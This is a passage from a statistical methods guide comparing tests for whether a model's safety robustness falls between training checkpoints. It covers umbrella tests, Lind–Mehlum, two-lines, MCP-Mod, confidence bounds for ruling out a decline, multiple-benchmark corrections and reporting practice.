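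With five checkpoints, the threshold for a drop between neighbours is about 2.2 standard errors, compared with 2.5 for the largest drop between any two checkpoints. Testing neighbours is therefore slightly better at detecting a sudden fall, but it is worse at detecting a slow one. If scores fall from 78% to 75%, 72% and then 69%, each step is about one standard error, counting only prompt noise, while the total drop of 9 points is more than three.

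Other monotonicity tests need far more data. Zhang and colleagues used one that fits slopes over many short stretches of the curve. In their simulations with 20 data points and high noise, it often missed shallow dips, while 50 points were usually enough. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) uses simulated samples of 100 to 500 observations.

### The Mack–Wolfe umbrella test

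Statisticians call a rise followed by a fall an umbrella pattern. Before the suspected peak, the Mack–Wolfe test counts pairs of observations in which the later one is higher. After the peak, it counts pairs in which the later one is lower. For pass/fail results, this again reduces to adding differences between scores. With the peak at the third checkpoint, the worked series gives

(12 + 18 + 6) + (8 + 7 − 1) = 50

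The first bracket measures the rise and the second measures the fall. Most of the total comes from the rise, which weakens the test as evidence of a reversal. The levelled-off series scores 26, all from the rise, and that is 2.6 standard errors counting only prompt noise.

The null hypothesis of the Mack-Wolfe test is that all groups are equal (Pohlert, 2017, *Mack-Wolfe Test for Umbrella Alternatives*). The alternative includes a pure rise, which is an umbrella with its peak at the last group (Larock, 2023, *Nonparametric tests for umbrella alternatives in stratified datasets*), so rejecting the null doesn't prove that robustness fell. An evaluator can use the test to locate a peak, but needs one of the earlier tests to show that robustness declined after it.

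If the peak isn't known beforehand, the evaluator calculates the standardised test statistic for every possible peak and keeps the largest. The evaluator then shuffles the observations between groups many times to see how large that maximum would be by chance. Shuffling individual answers accounts only for prompt noise. To include checkpoint noise, the evaluator needs several training runs and should treat each run's score at a checkpoint as one observation. O'Reilly's *Selected critical values for the null distribution of the peak-unknown Mack–Wolfe statistic* starts at three groups of three observations, which would mean three checkpoints from each of three runs. The test also assumes that the groups are independent, but checkpoints from the same runs are not.

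### Requiring a slope on both sides

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, fit a single curve, usually a quadratic, and test its slope at both ends of the data. To show a peak, the slope must be significantly positive at the start and significantly negative at the end:

b + 2c × x(first) > 0 and b + 2c × x(last) < 0

Their example is the Kuznets curve, the theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data from 29 countries, the quadratic term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the rich end was only 1.85 standard errors from zero. The evidence for a peak was therefore weaker than the quadratic term suggested.

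The test is better than just checking for a significant quadratic term, but it still assumes that a quadratic is the right shape. In the worked series, the fitted curve falls by 8.3 points per checkpoint at the end, although the last measured change was a rise of 1 point. The levelled-off series also passes the test with prompt noise alone (p = 0.02), even though it never falls. Simonsohn likewise objects that the result is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic.

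The two-lines test avoids this assumption. It fits one straight line to the early data and another to the late data, and it indicates a reversal only if both slopes are significant and have opposite signs. The true curve doesn't have to consist of straight lines, since each slope estimates the average change on its side of the split. The lines shouldn't be forced to meet, because that can produce many false positives.

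The difficulty is choosing where to split the data. According to its documentation, *twolines*, a program for running the test, fits a smooth curve and finds its highest or lowest interior point, then moves the split to give more data to the side with the weaker evidence. Simonsohn added robust standard errors after a reader found a false-positive rate of about 20% in a case where one part of the data was noisier than the other.

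Five checkpoints are too few for this method. The falling line slopes down by 3.5 points per checkpoint if it includes the peak of 78%, but it slopes up if the peak belongs only to the rising line, because the falling line then has just 70% and 71%. The two lines have four parameters between them, so five checkpoints leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. If the evaluator estimates noise from the scatter around the lines, a slope must be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant with five checkpoints, 4.3 with six and 2.4 with ten. The test can also miss a dip followed by a recovery, because the average slope may be upward on both sides.

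### MCP-Mod

Biostatisticians developed MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure and modelling", to choose doses in drug trials. Before the trial, researchers list several plausible curve shapes and give each one the set of weights that best detects it. They then apply each set of weights to the data and compare the largest standardised result with a threshold that allows for the number of shapes tried. If any results exceed the threshold, they fit the corresponding shapes to the data to estimate the right dose.

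Three candidate shapes give these results for the worked series, in standard errors:

| Shape | Weights | Prompt noise only | With checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Early rise, then level | −4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Peak in the middle | −4, 1, 6, 1, −4 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The threshold is about 2.1, so the procedure finds a significant pattern even with checkpoint noise. But it controls only the error of finding a pattern in a flat curve. The peaked shape is significant here largely because robustness rose at the start, and the shape without a fall fits slightly better.

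An evaluator can adapt MCP-Mod by choosing weights whose weighted sum is expected to be positive only if the underlying trend falls at some point. The weights must add up to zero, and the weights from any checkpoint to the end must add up to zero or less. For example, 0, 0, 2, −1, −1 compares the third checkpoint with the average of the last two. For the worked series, this comparison gives a result of 3.2 standard errors with prompt noise alone and 1.4 with checkpoint noise. Using several such sets of weights, each for a fall at a different time, would keep MCP-Mod's error control while testing the null hypothesis that the trend never falls.

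### The worked series under each test

| Test | Null hypothesis | Fewest checkpoints | p, prompt noise only | p, with checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best monotonic fit | Never falls | 3 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Largest drop from running best | Never falls | 3 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Largest drop between neighbours | Never falls | 3 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| Mack–Wolfe, unknown peak | All equal | 3, with several seeds | Below 0.001 | 0.05 |
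| Quadratic term | No bend | 4 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Lind–Mehlum | No slope reversal in the fitted curve | 4 | Below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Two lines | No change of slope direction | 6, preferably 10 or more | Depends on the split | Depends on the split |
| MCP-Mod, three shapes above | All equal | 4 | Below 0.001 | 0.01 |

The minimum of three checkpoints applies only if the evaluator has measured the noise separately. Five is a better minimum because the reversal then doesn't have to depend on a single checkpoint.

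Once checkpoint noise is included, the three tests of "never falls" show nothing unusual in the series, while the other tests are significant or close to it. An evaluator who ran them all and reported the smallest p-value would claim a reversal on weak evidence. With only a few checkpoints, the best default is the largest drop from the running best, because it assumes no particular shape and also works for a dip that recovers.

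### Choosing the peak after seeing the data

If the evaluator had chosen the interval between the third and fourth checkpoints before testing, a drop of 1.64 standard errors would be significant in a one-sided test. When they search all ten pairs of checkpoints for the largest drop, the threshold rises to about 2.5 standard errors. The simulated test corrects for this because it also searches each simulated run for its largest drop.

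An evaluator who chose the peak by looking at a graph cannot simulate that choice exactly. They can instead choose the suspected peak and low point on one half of the data and measure the drop between them on the other half. Splitting the data into halves of 250 prompts raises the standard error of the drop from 2.8 to 3.9 points, so an 8-point drop in the second half would be 2.0 standard errors. That would still be significant, because the evaluator tests only one drop on that half.

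Splitting the prompts in half doesn't correct for checkpoint noise, because both halves test the same weights. Suppose robustness is flat apart from 4 points of checkpoint noise. If the evaluator picks the largest drop using one half of the prompts, that drop will average about 6 points in the other half, even though training has no lasting effect. To correct for checkpoint noise, the evaluator has to choose the peak in one training run and test it in another, or at least test nearby checkpoints that weren't used to choose it.

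### What three seeds add

Suppose the developer repeats the training with two more seeds and the average scores over the three runs are still 60%, 72%, 78%, 70% and 71%. If the noise is independent between runs, the standard error of the 8-point drop shrinks from 6.3 points to 6.3/√3, or 3.6 points. The drop is then 2.2 standard errors, which is significant if the evaluator chose the interval in advance but not if they searched the scores for a drop.

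This calculation relies on an outside estimate of the noise. Three runs alone give only a rough estimate. Suppose robustness falls by 8, 2 and 11 points between the third and fourth checkpoints. The average drop is 7 points and its standard error is 2.6 points, so the drop is 2.6 times its standard error. With three runs, the one-sided threshold is 2.9 times, so the drop isn't significant even though robustness fell in every run.

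The evaluator should also leave out the first run if they used it to choose where to look. The remaining drops, 2 and 11 points, average 6.5 with a standard error of 4.5. If each new run were equally likely to rise or fall, both would fall one time in four. Drops in all five of five new seeds would be much stronger evidence, because they would occur only one time in 32 under the same assumption.

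If the reversal comes at a different time in each run, a fixed interval will miss some of it. In that case, the evaluator can find the largest drop in each new run and compare the average of these drops with the same average from simulated flat runs.

### Supporting a claim of no reversal

As with the no-effect level, finding no significant fall doesn't show that robustness held up. Zhao and Kaplan give an example from economics where researchers treated data as consistent with a rising curve because one fitted inside the confidence band. If the band is wide enough, a rising curve could fit even if the estimates fell at every step.

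They suggest reversing the null hypothesis, so that the evaluator must reject "robustness falls or stays level" to show a rise. In data on 29,501 people, they found no significant fall in income between successive levels of education, but could demonstrate a rise in only three of the six intervals. This is too strict for safety training, because a model whose robustness has levelled off could never pass.

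The margin avoids this problem. The evaluator compares it with an upper bound on the largest drop:

U = the largest value of (earlier score − later score + 1.64 × standard error), over all pairs of checkpoints

If U is below the margin, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that robustness didn't drop by as much as the margin between any two tested checkpoints. The formula needs no correction for the number of pairs, because every pair has to pass. The same logic applies to Lind and Mehlum's test, which requires both slopes to be significant.

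With a margin of 5 points, the results are:

| Series | Upper bound, prompt noise only | Upper bound, with checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 72, 78, 70, 71 | 12.5 points | 18.4 points |
| 60, 72, 73, 73, 73 | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

The worked series therefore supports neither a reversal in training nor its absence. The levelled-off series supports the claim that none of these five sets of weights is 5 points less robust than an earlier one, but not the same claim about the underlying trend. Testing more prompts wouldn't change that, because checkpoint noise alone puts the bound above 9 points. Averaging five training runs would lower the bound to 4.7 points if the average scores were the same. In practice, getting it below 5 points would usually take more runs, because even a flat curve rarely gives three equal scores.

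The claim covers only tested checkpoints. To extend it to the steps between them, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how quickly robustness can change. If it can change by at most L points per step, and two checkpoints G steps apart have the same true robustness, then

deepest possible dip between them = L × G / 2

If scores change by at most 0.01 points per step, a gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints could hide a dip of up to 5 points. But the image classifier in Pan's experiment lost 33 points of robustness in 100 batches. At that rate, checkpoints would have to be within about 30 batches of each other to rule out a 5-point dip, before allowing for noise in the scores. Evaluators who rely on a smoothness assumption should therefore state the limit they used and their evidence for it.

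### Several benchmarks

Testing 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive when there are no real reversals. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of benchmarks. Kappenberg and colleagues describe Holm's method as a more powerful alternative with the same protection against false positives.

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold each time a p-value passes. Suppose five benchmarks give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. The first is below its threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the second is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The third is above 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, so the method stops with two reversals. Bonferroni's method would have found only one. Both methods remain valid when benchmarks share checkpoint noise, provided that each p-value accounts for that noise.

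A claim that no benchmark had a reversal needs no such correction, because every benchmark has to pass its test. The claim is harder to support with more benchmarks, though. An evaluator who cares most about one benchmark, such as resistance to requests for help with biological weapons, can name it in advance as the main test and treat the others as exploratory.

### What to report

A report should give the training step and the number of successes and attempts for every tested checkpoint, so that readers can repeat the analysis. It should also state the estimated checkpoint noise and its source. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with noisy scores across a whole run also tended to be noisy at the end (R² = 0.95), but they studied tests of ability in pretraining. If the estimate comes from another kind of training or test, the report should warn that it may not apply and show how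 the conclusion changes if the noise is larger or smaller.

The evaluator should also report the null hypothesis and the test, whether they chose these and the suspected interval before seeing the scores, and any other tests they tried. The size of the largest drop and its confidence interval are more useful than a p-value alone, especially when reported alongside the margin. The evaluator should also state how many training runs the result covers.

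A fair summary of the worked series would be: "Measured robustness fell from 78% to 70% between the third and fourth checkpoints. The fourth checkpoint is probably less robust than the third, but with 4 points of checkpoint noise, a flat run would show a drop this large about half the time. We can't rule out a decline larger than our 5-point margin. These results come from one training run and don't cover the steps between checkpoints."
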